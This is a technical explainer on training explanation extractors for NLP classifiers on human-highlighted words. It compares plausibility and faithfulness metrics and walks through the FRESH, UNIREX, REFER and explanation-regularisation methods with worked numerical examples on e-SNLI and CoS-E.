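# How training explanation extractors on human highlights affects plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy

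## Highlights, extractors and the measures applied to them

A highlight is a set of words in a text that a person has marked as the reason for the text's label. Researchers in natural language processing compare highlights with the explanations that software gives for a classifier's decisions. They also train the software on highlights so that it learns to select the words a person would select. This training, called highlight supervision, makes the explanations look more human. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes the explanations a truer account of the classifier, and whether it makes the classifier more accurate.

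*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from its dataset in which the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, meaning that if the premise is true, the hypothesis is false. An annotator saw both sentences and the label, marked the words that seemed essential to the label, and then wrote a reason: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Annotators had to reuse at least half of their marked words in the reason, so this annotator very probably marked "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed".

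### The classifier and the component that explains it

The task model is the classifier whose decisions need explaining. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes its usual form, in which an encoder turns the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) into vectors, and an output layer turns the vectors into one score per label. The model predicts the label with the highest score. The scores, rescaled to add up to one, also serve as the model's confidence in each label. For a multiple-choice question, the model reads the question joined to each answer option in turn, gives each combination one score, and predicts the option with the highest score.

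The extractor explains a prediction by giving each token a score, which should measure how strongly that token pushed the task model towards the predicted label. To make the scores readable, researchers usually keep only the highest-scoring k per cent of tokens. An extractor can be a fixed formula applied to the task model's internal quantities, or a neural network with its own weights. Only a network can learn directly from highlights, because a formula has nothing to adjust and any training has to change the task model instead.

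People can also explain a label in free text, as the annotator above did with the sentence about hands. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) point out in *REFER* that a highlight, unlike free text, doesn't show how the selected words relate. "Stick" and "empty-handed" are the right words to highlight, but the reader has to infer that holding a stick occupies a hand. However, a highlight is easy to compare with an extractor's output because both are selections from the same list of tokens.

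### Two collections of highlights

e-SNLI adds explanations to an older corpus, Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI). The task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is neutral. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, summarise how SNLI came about. Its builders took premises from existing image captions and asked crowd workers to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels, which produced a balanced set of about 570,000 pairs.

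Camburu and colleagues then put the pairs, with their correct labels, before 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Marking came first and writing second. The rules for marking depended on the label:

- for entailment, at least one word in the premise;
- for contradiction, at least one word in each sentence;
- for neutral pairs, words in the hypothesis only.

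The rule that annotators could highlight only the hypothesis in neutral pairs was meant to stress that the relation runs one way and to keep workers from confusing the two sentences. It can also exclude words that the annotator's reasoning depends on. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman standing behind, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The annotator wrote that a child need not be a daughter, nor a woman a mother, but could mark only "daughter" and "mother". A classifier should compare "woman" with "mother" here, yet an extractor that reports both words will disagree with the highlight.

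For entailment pairs, Camburu and colleagues required annotators to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise does not repeat. For neutral and contradictory pairs, they encouraged annotators to mention everything relevant but accepted an explanation that named a single element. They collected one annotation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

The second collection, Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E), comes from Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. It covers an existing set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One question in the five-option version asks what a friend greeting you would say, and the options are "say hello", "greet", "associate", "socialize" and "smile". Workers saw the question, the options and the correct answer. They were asked why that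 answer was the most appropriate, and instructed to mark the words in the question that justified it and then write a short explanation. They could not continue without marking something and writing at least four words. Only one worker annotated each question.

CoS-E has two versions, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses. The earlier version has three answer options per question, with 7,610 training questions and 950 validation questions. The later version has five options, with 9,741 training questions and 1,221 validation questions. Most experiments on highlight supervision take the five-option version from a benchmark that dropped a few dozen questions because they had no usable highlight, leaving 10,917 in total. Random guessing on this version has an expected accuracy of 20%.

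Both datasets contain free-text explanations as well as highlights, which allows a comparison of how much each reveals about the answer. Rajani and colleagues gave human explanations to BERT, a widely used neural text encoder, during both training and validation. Its accuracy on three-option questions was 63.8% without explanations, 70.0% with the marked words and 89.8% with the written sentences. They call the comparison unfair because the people who wrote the sentences knew the answer, and 58% of the sentences contain it. On e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the written explanation, without the premise or hypothesis, and it was correct 96.83% of the time. Results about free-text explanations therefore cannot be assumed to hold for highlights.

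### A common benchmark

Before 2019, groups working on highlights used different datasets, formats and scoring methods. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven collections into one format of inputs, outputs and highlights. The collections are e-SNLI, CoS-E, and five others covering film reviews, medical trial reports, fact-checking, yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages, and reading comprehension. Average text length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to almost 4,800 in the trial reports. The benchmark also fixed the division into training, validation and test data, supplied baseline systems, and proposed a common set of measures. DeYoung and colleagues made modest claims for the measures and described faithfulness in particular as an open research problem. They gave no single measure priority and preferred to call their leaderboard a "results board".

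They also recorded whether each dataset's highlights cover all the evidence or only enough to justify the label. For film reviews and some other datasets, they paid annotators to mark all the evidence in the test texts. They listed e-SNLI as already more or less complete. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini disagree, citing the neutral rule and the permission to name one element. The collection rules support their view, at least for the neutral and contradictory pairs, which make up about two thirds of the corpus. If an annotator stopped at the first clue, an extractor that finds a second valid one loses marks.

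### Plausibility and faithfulness

The benchmark's scores fall into two families, plausibility and faithfulness, and the dispute centers on the distinction between them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions that most later work adopts. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

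An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and then used to explain a classifier's decisions. The generator learns what reasons people give, but its training does not guarantee that the classifier used those reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and who takes the explanation as an account of how the model works. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. A separate extractor trained only on highlights has much the same problem as the text generator, because it could mark "stick" and "empty-handed" every time while the task model was responding to something else.

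Camburu and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a document classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had examined. It distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, largely by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A faithful highlight would mark those words. No reader would accept them as a reason for calling a text Christian, so the highlight would help people see that the classifier had learned the wrong thing. Training the extractor to prefer words that humans would highlight could hide this problem without fixing it.

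Jacovi and Goldberg use the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to recommend how faithfulness should be tested. People should not judge it, because anyone who knew how the model reasons would not need the explanation. The test should not use the correct labels either, since a faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. They also argue against testing whether explanations help users make better decisions. They describe an invented system that marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with marked content words and would make better decisions, even though the marks have no connection with how the classifier reached its predictions. Finally, they recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Explanations simplify the model, so every method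 will differ from it on some input and would fail a strict yes-or-no test.

### Scores for overlap with people

The usual stand-in for plausibility is overlap with human highlights. Let H be the set of tokens the person marked and E the set the extractor selected. Precision is the share of E that is also in H, and recall is the share of H that is also in E. Token F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to:

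token F1 = 2 × |H ∩ E| / (|H| + |E|)

Intersection-over-union, a measure from computer vision, divides the shared tokens by all the tokens that either party chose:

intersection-over-union = |H ∩ E| / |H ∪ E|

Both measures range from 0 to 1. DeYoung and colleagues apply the second to continuous spans of text. They count a predicted span as a match if its value against at least one human span exceeds 0.5, and then compute an F1 score over the matches, so a span that is one word too long can still count as a full match.

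Token F1 requires a threshold to convert the extractor's score for each token into a yes or no. The area under the precision-recall curve doesn't require choosing a single threshold. Precision and recall are computed at a series of thresholds, from one so high that only the top-scoring token is selected to one so low that every token is. These values are plotted against each other, and the area under the resulting curve is large when the extractor ranks the human-marked tokens above the others.

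A perfect score is unrealistic because people disagree about which words to highlight. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of the three annotators with the majority of the three and found an average token F1 of 0.80. This slightly overstates agreement, since each annotator's own highlights count toward the majority. An extractor that scores 0.80 on e-SNLI is therefore about as close to the consensus as a person is. On CoS-E, DeYoung and colleagues re-annotated 100 examples themselves, and their highlights matched the existing ones with a token F1 of 0.65.

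Overlap has another limit as a measure of plausibility. The person marked words that support the correct label, but the extractor has to explain the predicted label, which may be different. Chan and colleagues give the example of a film review containing the words "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description". One system scored well on overlap because it selected words much like the human highlight, but it labelled the review positive. Five people who saw the selected words next to the prediction rated the match between them at 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

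### Scores for influence on the model

The faithfulness scores leave people out and run the task model again on altered text. Write x for the full text, r for the selected tokens, and m(x) for the model's confidence, on the full text, in the label it predicts there. Comprehensiveness measures what happens when the selected tokens go:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

If those tokens really drove the prediction, confidence should fall a long way, so higher values count as more faithful. Sufficiency measures what happens when only the selected tokens remain:

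sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here, by contrast, lower values count as more faithful, because confidence should hardly fall if the tokens were enough for the prediction. The name is misleading, since a high sufficiency score means that the tokens were insufficient. Both formulas measure confidence in the label the model predicted from the full text, whether or not that label is correct. Either score is negative when the altered text makes the model more confident in that label than the full text did.

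Scores like these depend on how many tokens the extractor may select, so DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results. On long documents, the smallest cut-offs select a phrase or a sentence. On a 16-token e-SNLI sentence, one per cent is less than one word, so the average depends almost entirely on the larger cut-offs. The altered texts are often ungrammatical, and the approach assumes that each word contributes separately. Jacovi and Goldberg list this as an assumption of the field but do not necessarily endorse it.

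Suppose a person reading the pair about the stick marks the four words "holds", "a", "stick" and "empty-handed", and the extractor selects the five words "adult", "holds", "stick", "walking" and "empty-handed". Three words appear in both selections. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4, so token F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67. The two selections contain six different words in total, so intersection-over-union is 3/6, or 0.50. The benchmark's rule for spans requires a value above 0.50, so this value would not count as a match.

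If the task model's confidence in "contradiction" is 0.90 on the full pair, 0.55 without the extractor's five words, and 0.80 with only those five, then comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The selected words account for a good deal of the model's confidence and are almost enough to support the prediction alone, but the 0.55 that remains without them must come from something else.

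The overlap scores in this example don't depend on the task model. With a different classifier and the same five words, token F1 would still be 0.67, but comprehensiveness might be 0.60 or zero. Similarly, a different annotator would change the overlap scores but not comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Neither kind of score is computed from the other, so if training on highlights improves both, something in the training must cause it.

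The two families of measures gave different results in the baselines that DeYoung and colleagues ran. They took one trained classifier per dataset and scored its input tokens in several ways. Attention uses the weights the network applies when combining tokens. The gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's representation. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs. A random ordering served as the lower reference point. None of these methods was trained on highlights.

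| Dataset | Scoring method | Area under precision-recall curve (higher = closer to people) | Comprehensiveness (higher = more faithful) | Sufficiency (lower = more faithful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| CoS-E | Gradient | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| CoS-E | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| CoS-E | Random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
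| e-SNLI | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On CoS-E, LIME agrees with people less well than a random ordering does, yet removing its top words lowers the classifier's confidence about three times as much as removing random words. Attention agrees with people best on that dataset, but both its agreement and its comprehensiveness are barely above chance. On e-SNLI the measures do not conflict, and LIME scores best on all of them. A random ordering gets an area of 0.59 on CoS-E, a score that would beat every method in the table on e-SNLI, so raw scores from different datasets cannot be compared directly.

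### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

Highlight supervision may also change how often the task model is right. Researchers usually measure this with accuracy on CoS-E and macro F1 on e-SNLI. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for e-SNLI's three labels, and it does not measure word overlap. The meaning of these scores depends on where the test texts come from.

In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data. For a classifier trained on SNLI, these are the SNLI test pairs, with premises from the same caption corpora and hypotheses that workers wrote under the same instructions. These pairs share the training data's quirks. Camburu and colleagues cite a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses, and that a network given only the hypothesis gets 67% of SNLI labels right, about twice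 the rate of guessing. A classifier can rely on such cues without losing accuracy on an in-distribution test.

Out-of-distribution test data come from a different source than the training data or have been deliberately altered. MNLI has the same task and labels as SNLI, but Ghasemi Madani and Minervini describe it as drawing on a broader range of written and spoken English, with more subjects and levels of formality. HANS is a set of sentence pairs built to catch classifiers that use shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. This works on many ordinary pairs but fails when the premise is "The judge thanked the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer thanked the judge". Contrast sets are a milder test, in which researchers make small changes to existing examples, only some of which change the correct label. A new source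 can lower accuracy even when the task stays the same. Rajani and colleagues cite a 25% drop in accuracy for a model trained on SNLI and tested on SICK-E, another inference dataset.

Highlights are scarce outside the datasets built to contain them. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini had to highlight 50 MNLI pairs by hand to measure plausibility on that dataset. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't require human highlights, so researchers can compute them on any text the task model can process. For most unfamiliar test sets, they are the only explanation scores available.

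## How highlights are used in training

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the desired one. Highlight supervision adds a loss that grows as an explanation differs more from the words a person marked. Using this loss to train only the extractor's weights can bring explanations closer to human highlights without changing the task model's decisions. Those decisions can change too if the loss is used to train the task model's weights.

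### Early methods

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) used highlights, which they called annotator rationales, to train a text classifier. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini credit them with the contrast example, a copy of a text without the words that justify its label. A classifier that relies on those words should be less confident in the label for the copy than for the original text. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) extended the use of highlights to neural networks by training a classifier that explicitly identified the sentences supporting a text's category.

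In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained models by constraining the models' explanations directly. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) lists them among the researchers who penalised the squared difference between a model's importance scores and human ones. It also lists them among those who replaced highlights for each text with a general rule for the whole task, such as a list of words that ought to matter.

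Another line of work began with Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), who used one network to select words and a second to predict the label from them. Their system learned from labels alone, but having a separate extractor let later researchers apply highlights without changing the classifier. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, kept this division in their system, FRESH. UNIREX and REFER also have extractors with their own weights. Explanation regularisation, the approach of Ross and his co-authors, has no separate extractor.

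| Design | Weights the highlight loss changes | Text behind the final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH (2020) | Extractor | Selected words only |
| UNIREX (2022), separate encoders | Extractor | Full text |
| UNIREX (2022), shared encoder | Extractor, including the encoder it shares with the task model | Full text |
| REFER (2023) | Extractor | Full text, according to its equations |
| Explanation regularisation (2017 onwards) | Task model | Full text |

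### FRESH: select first, then predict

Lei and his co-authors trained their two networks together, which is difficult because selecting a word is an all-or-nothing step. They had to draw many possible selections at random and average what each one taught the network. Jain and colleagues found that the results varied a good deal from run to run and that the system needed a long search for good settings. FRESH avoids this by training its parts separately:

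1. A support model learns to predict the label from the full text. Its attention weights or gradients supply an importance score for each token, and its predictions have no further use.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a selection. It can be a simple rule that takes the top k per cent of tokens, or the unbroken stretch with the highest total score. It can also be a network that learns to reproduce such selections.
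3. A classifier learns to predict the label from the selected words, and sees nothing else in training or in use.

This classifier is the task model because FRESH explains its decisions. Where human highlights exist, Jain and colleagues set k to the highlights' average length, rounded to the nearest 10%, which gives 30% for film reviews. They call the explanations faithful by construction because unselected words cannot affect the prediction. The guarantee holds even if the importance scores misrepresent the support model, because those scores only help decide what the classifier reads.

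This system can train on human highlights when its extractor is a network. Without them, the extractor learns to pick the tokens that scored highest in the support model. Jain and colleagues added human highlights for 20%, 50% or all of the training texts. This raised the classifier's score slightly on medical trial reports but not on reading comprehension. They also trained Lei's system on highlights, by adding a loss that penalised its extractor for disagreeing with them.

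The highlight loss in FRESH changes only the extractor's weights, but it strongly influences the classifier because the extractor controls the classifier's entire input. In the e-SNLI pair about the adult with a stick, the adult holds the stick in the premise and is walking away empty-handed in the hypothesis. If the extractor learns to select "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed", the classifier has to learn contradiction from those three words. It can't use "walking" as a shortcut or "away" as legitimate evidence.

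Chan and colleagues object that such pipelines guarantee only sufficiency. The classifier reads only the selected words, so they are always enough for its prediction, but the selection may omit other words that could have supported the label. Chan and colleagues also argue that hiding most of the text usually lowers accuracy. Jain and colleagues concede that their method shows which words the classifier received, but not why the extractor chose them or how the classifier combined them.

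### UNIREX with separate encoders

UNIREX lets the task model read the full text and tries to obtain faithfulness through training. In the version that Chan and colleagues call Dual LM (LM stands for language model), the task model and the extractor are two networks of the same type, each with its own encoder. Training minimises a sum of losses:

total loss = task loss + α_f × faithfulness loss + α_p × highlight loss

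The coefficients α_f and α_p set how much each added loss counts. The faithfulness loss has one part for comprehensiveness and one for sufficiency, each with its own coefficient, so the full objective is:

L = L_task + α_c × L_comp + α_s × L_suff + α_p × L_highlight

Chan and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for each coefficient and found that 0.5 usually worked best for the two faithfulness parts. Both networks were copies of BigBird-Base, a text encoder that accepts up to 4,096 tokens.

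The task loss is the usual cross-entropy. If p(x) is the task model's confidence in the correct label after reading text x, then

L_task = CE(x) = −log p(x)

The loss is zero when the model is certain of the correct label, and it grows without limit as that confidence falls towards zero.

The highlight loss treats each token as a separate yes-or-no question. Let h_t be 1 if the person marked token t and 0 otherwise, and let e_t be the extractor's score for that token, between 0 and 1. Chan and colleagues print the loss as

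L_highlight = −Σ_t h_t × log e_t

This formula has no term for unmarked words, so an extractor could reduce it to zero by giving every word a score of 1. But Chan and colleagues call it binary cross-entropy, and the standard form of that loss also penalises high scores on unmarked words:

L_highlight = −Σ_t [h_t × log e_t + (1 − h_t) × log(1 − e_t)]

The trained extractors rank marked words well above unmarked ones. The shorter formula does not reward this ranking, so the code probably uses the standard form.

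Write r for the words the extractor selected. The comprehensiveness loss starts from a difference in cross-entropy:

D_comp = CE(x) − CE(x without r)

L_comp = max(−m_c, D_comp) + m_c

If the task model depends more on the selected words, removing them raises its loss more, which lowers D_comp. Without a limit, training could keep reducing the total loss by worsening the model's predictions on the shortened text. The margin m_c prevents this because L_comp reaches its minimum of zero once the cross-entropy on the shortened text exceeds that on the full text by m_c.

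The sufficiency loss has the same structure:

D_suff = CE(r) − CE(x)

L_suff = max(−m_s, D_suff) + m_s

The sufficiency loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the correct label from the selected words alone. With a margin above zero, it continues to fall even after the model predicts the label as well from those words as from the full text. Chan and colleagues also tried the absolute difference between the cross-entropies for the selected words and the full text, which is lowest when the model predicts the label equally well from both.

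Unlike the evaluation scores of the same names, these losses use logarithms of the model's confidence, and they are based on its confidence in the correct label rather than the predicted one. Chan and colleagues chose the correct label because the model's predictions keep changing during training. They compute the losses for several values of k and average the results.

With both faithfulness coefficients at 0.5, the full-text terms in the two faithfulness losses cancel. As long as neither loss has reached its margin, the task model therefore minimises

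CE(x) − 0.5 × CE(x without r) + 0.5 × CE(r)

plus a constant. It has to predict the right label from the full text and from the selected words, while becoming worse at predicting it from the words left over.

### One pair through a training step

Suppose a person marked "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed" in the pair about the stick. The pair has 14 words, so a cut-off of 20% selects three after rounding. The numbers that follow are invented.

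The extractor gives "stick" a score of 0.8, "empty-handed" 0.7, "walking" 0.6 and "holds" 0.4, with lower scores for the other words in the pair. It selects "stick", "empty-handed" and "walking". "Holds" adds −log 0.4, or 0.92, to the highlight loss because the person marked it and its score is low. "Walking" also adds 0.92 because the person left it unmarked and its score is high. The largest corrections to the extractor's weights will therefore raise the score of "holds" and lower that of "walking".

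Meanwhile, the task model reads three versions of the pair:

| Input | Text | Confidence in "contradiction" | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pair | An adult dressed in black holds a stick / An adult is walking away, empty-handed | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Without the selected words | An adult dressed in black holds a / An adult is away | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| Selected words only | stick / walking empty-handed | 0.70 | 0.357 |

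D_comp is 0.105 − 0.511, or −0.406, and D_suff is 0.357 − 0.105, or 0.252. If both margins are 1, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.594 and the sufficiency loss is 1.252. With coefficients of 0.5, the task model's total loss is 0.105 + 0.297 + 0.626 = 1.028. Training reduces this loss by changing the model's weights so that its confidence falls on the second input and rises on the third.

The faithfulness losses depend on the extractor's choice, but they can't correct it. Training follows gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a quantity changed slightly. If the score of "holds" rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the top three words remain the same, so the task model receives the same inputs and its loss doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero, and it stays zero until "holds" overtakes "walking", when the selection changes abruptly and no gradient exists. Chan and colleagues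 accept this limitation in Dual LM, where the highlight loss trains the extractor, and the task and faithfulness losses train the task model.

The human marks can therefore influence the task model only through the extractor. They change which words the extractor selects, and the faithfulness loss then gives the task model different truncated texts. After enough training, the extractor selects "holds" instead of "walking", and the task model has to predict contradiction from "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed". It also has to give contradiction a lower probability when its input is only "An adult dressed in black a" and "An adult is walking away".

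When α_f is zero, the highlights cannot affect the task model. Chan and colleagues also ran this configuration, which amounts to an ordinary classifier alongside an extractor trained to imitate human highlights. On e-SNLI, the task model's macro F1 differs by 0.02 points from that of a classifier trained without any highlights. On SST, a collection of short film reviews, its accuracy is about one point higher (94.9% against 93.8%). The SST gap must come from random variation or the choice of settings, and it gives an idea of how large an improvement has to be before it can be attributed to highlights.

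Chan and colleagues added highlight supervision to their own variant of FRESH. On both e-SNLI and CoS-E, its overlap scores match to four decimal places those of the Dual LM with α_f set to zero, even though the two systems have very different task models. This would happen if each extractor learned from the highlights alone.

An attribution method looks for the words behind a fixed model's decision, whereas Dual LM changes the model to fit the explanation. Its extractor selects words that a person would mark, and training changes the task model until its predictions depend on those words. Chan and colleagues replaced the extractor with the human highlights in one run and with their exact inverse in another. The task model came to depend on the inverse highlights about as much as on the real ones, as measured by comprehensiveness. Because training can make a model depend on almost any selection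 of words, high faithfulness after this kind of training doesn't imply that the selected words are good evidence.

Another problem with joint training is that the highlights explain the correct label even when the task model predicts a different one. Chan and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because the task model learns to predict the correct label while the extractor learns the highlight that goes with it. This argument works when the task model is nearly always right, as on e-SNLI, but is weaker on CoS-E, where the model gets more than a third of the questions wrong.

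Chan and colleagues designed the method to work with few highlights. Half of each batch of 32 examples comes from texts with highlights, however few there are, and the highlight loss applies only to that half. On SST, highlights for 0.5% of the training texts amount to about 35 reviews, each of which appears nearly 200 times while every other review appears once. The extractor learns surprisingly well from them, but the same batches also train the task model, so a change in the task model's accuracy could come from this repetition as well as from the highlights.

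### UNIREX with a shared encoder

In the Shared LM version of UNIREX, the task model and the extractor share one encoder. One small output layer, called a head, uses the encoder's vectors to predict the label, and a second head uses them to give each token an importance score.

The objective is the same as in Dual LM, but the losses now update different weights. The highlight loss trains the extractor's head, the task and faithfulness losses train the label head, and all of them train the encoder. When "holds" scores too low in the pair about the stick, correcting its score also changes the vectors the task model uses to predict "contradiction". Highlights can therefore affect the task model even when α_f is zero.

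Chan and colleagues describe the shared encoder as a simple approximation to training the whole system end to end. Gradients from the faithfulness losses still cannot pass through the selection to the extractor's head, so these losses can only change the vectors that the head receives. Chan and colleagues expect sharing the encoder to make the extractor more faithful, because it gives the extractor more information about how the task model works. They expect the separate encoders of Dual LM to favour plausibility instead, because the extractor then has a whole network for learning what people mark.

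The size of the extractor's head has a similar effect. On SST, replacing the usual single layer with a larger head brought the selections closer to human highlights, but Chan and colleagues conclude that it also made them less faithful. Their measurements only partly support this conclusion. Sufficiency worsened from 0.113 to 0.154 with the largest head, but comprehensiveness was highest with the middle-sized one.

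A shared encoder lets the highlights directly influence the task model, but it doesn't determine how they affect its predictions. The encoder's vectors can separately represent whether a person would mark a word and which label fits the text, so the label head can use the label information without the highlight information. Only the faithfulness loss specifically trains the label prediction to depend on the selected words.

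### REFER: gradients through the selection

REFER returns to separate encoders and uses the same losses as UNIREX, but its faithfulness losses also train the extractor. This requires a gradient for the selection step, where the true gradient is zero or doesn't exist. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini estimate this gradient with adaptive implicit maximum likelihood estimation (AIMLE), which Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert published in 2023.

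AIMLE compares the extractor's selection with the one it would have made if its scores had been more favourable to the task model. Let s be the list of scores, and let top-k(s) be a list with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to this second list. For each word, g measures how the loss would change if the word's entry rose slightly from its present value of 0 or 1. This gradient exists because the task model, unlike the selection step, responds smoothly to its input. The estimated gradient for the scores is

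top-k(s + ε) − top-k(s − λ × g + ε)

Here ε is random noise that varies the selections during training, and λ sets how far the scores move before the second selection. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini print a plus sign in front of λ. When training adjusts the scores in the usual way, by subtracting the gradient, a plus sign would favour words that increase the loss, so the sign should be a minus.

In the pair about the stick, for example, the scores are again 0.8 for "stick", 0.7 for "empty-handed", 0.6 for "walking" and 0.4 for "holds". Suppose that g is −0.5 for "holds", because adding this word to the selection would help the task model recognise the contradiction. Suppose also that g is 0.1 for "walking", because this word makes the contradiction slightly harder to recognise, and zero for all other words.

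Without noise and with λ at 1, the adjusted score is 0.9 for "holds" and 0.5 for "walking". The second selection is "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed". Subtracting it from the first selection gives 1 for "walking", −1 for "holds" and 0 for everything else. The training step subtracts a small fraction of this result from the scores, which lowers the score for "walking" and raises the score for "holds". The extractor is thus corrected by the task model, which is impossible in Dual LM.

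The gradient estimate depends on the choice of λ. At 0.1, "holds" would rise only to 0.45 and "walking" would fall only to 0.59, so the two selections would be the same and the estimated gradient would be zero again. If λ is very large, the second selection depends almost entirely on g rather than on the extractor's own scores. The user had to choose λ in the original 2021 method. AIMLE adjusts it automatically during training, and Ghasemi Madani and Minervini describe its estimates as having low bias and low variance.

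The highlight loss doesn't need this procedure, because it compares the scores directly with the human marks. In this example, it and the faithfulness losses both raise the score of "holds" and lower the score of "walking". They would conflict if the task model had learned that "walking" usually appears in contradictions. The faithfulness losses would then keep the word in the explanation, and the highlight loss would remove it. In Dual LM, only the task model can adapt to resolve such a conflict. In REFER, the extractor can adapt as well, and the coefficients help determine which of them changes more.

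AIMLE lets gradients pass from the task model to the extractor, but the highlight loss still changes only the extractor's weights because it depends only on the extractor's scores. As in Dual LM, the highlights affect the task model through the truncated texts in the faithfulness losses, if the task model makes its final prediction from the full text.

The description of REFER is ambiguous about whether the model predicts from the selected words alone or from the full text. In their introduction, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini write that the extractor selects the most important words, "which are then used by the model to generate a prediction". This would make REFER a select-then-predict pipeline like FRESH. However, their equations imply that the model predicts from the full text. The task loss is computed on the full text, and the sufficiency loss compares a prediction from the selected words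 with one from the full text. Their diagram of the training process is consistent with the equations, because it shows the extractor learning from the highlight, sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses but not from the task loss.

However, one of their results is hard to reconcile with the equations. They also trained REFER with the highlight loss but no faithfulness loss. If the task model reads the full text, highlights cannot affect its training in this configuration, so it should perform like the task model in a Dual LM trained the same way. But on e-SNLI, its macro F1 was 87.8, compared with 90.8 for the Dual LM, and its sufficiency was 0.18, compared with 0.37. A task model trained on selected words would show this pattern, because it would have less evidence for its predictions but more practice with short selections. Differences in tuning might also explain the results.

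Judging by the equations, which are the most explicit statement of the method, the complete REFER system probably predicts from the full text, though the result with highlights alone leaves some doubt. If REFER instead predicted only from selected words, its highlights would affect every decision as directly as they do in FRESH, and a change in its accuracy would need a different explanation.

### Explanation regularisation

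Explanation regularisation has no separate extractor. A fixed formula computes importance scores from the task model, and the highlight loss compares them with the human marks:

total loss = task loss + coefficient × distance(a, h)

Here a is the list of importance scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and h is the human highlight. Training can correct these scores only by changing the task model. If "holds" scores too low, for example, the task model has to change until the formula gives the word a higher score.

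Joshi and colleagues compare two such formulas. The first uses the attention weights from the last layer of the task model. The second, input times gradient, multiplies each number in a token's vector by how strongly the model's score for a label responds to that number, then adds up the results. A token gets a high score if its vector contributes a lot to the label's score. During training, the formulas are applied to the correct label because that is the label the highlight explains.

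Training through the second formula takes a lot of computation because the scores are themselves gradients, and training has to compute how they change with the model's weights. Joshi and colleagues chose input times gradient because it needs only one backward pass through the network for each text. Integrated gradients, a related method, averages gradients over many passes, 50 by default. Chan and colleagues reduced this to three when they used it in training. With three passes, the scores are a rougher approximation of what the method is supposed to measure, and the highlight loss uses these scores to correct the task model.

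Several formulas can measure the distance between the scores and the highlight. For example, the words "holds", "stick", "empty-handed" and "walking" have scores of 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The person marked the first three, so their targets are 1, and the target for "walking" is 0. Over these four words, the mean absolute error is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 4, or 0.43. The mean squared error is 0.21, and a larger share of it comes from "holds" and "walking", which have the largest errors.

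Both errors penalise any marked word that scores below 1, as if all the marked words were equally important. The order loss, which Joshi and colleagues take from earlier work, requires only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one. "Stick" and "empty-handed" already score higher than "walking", so they add nothing to the loss. "Holds" adds (0.4/0.6 − 1)², or 0.11, and the loss falls to zero once its score reaches that of "walking". Joshi and colleagues recommend this loss for highlights that may contain mistakes, because the exact scores no longer matter.

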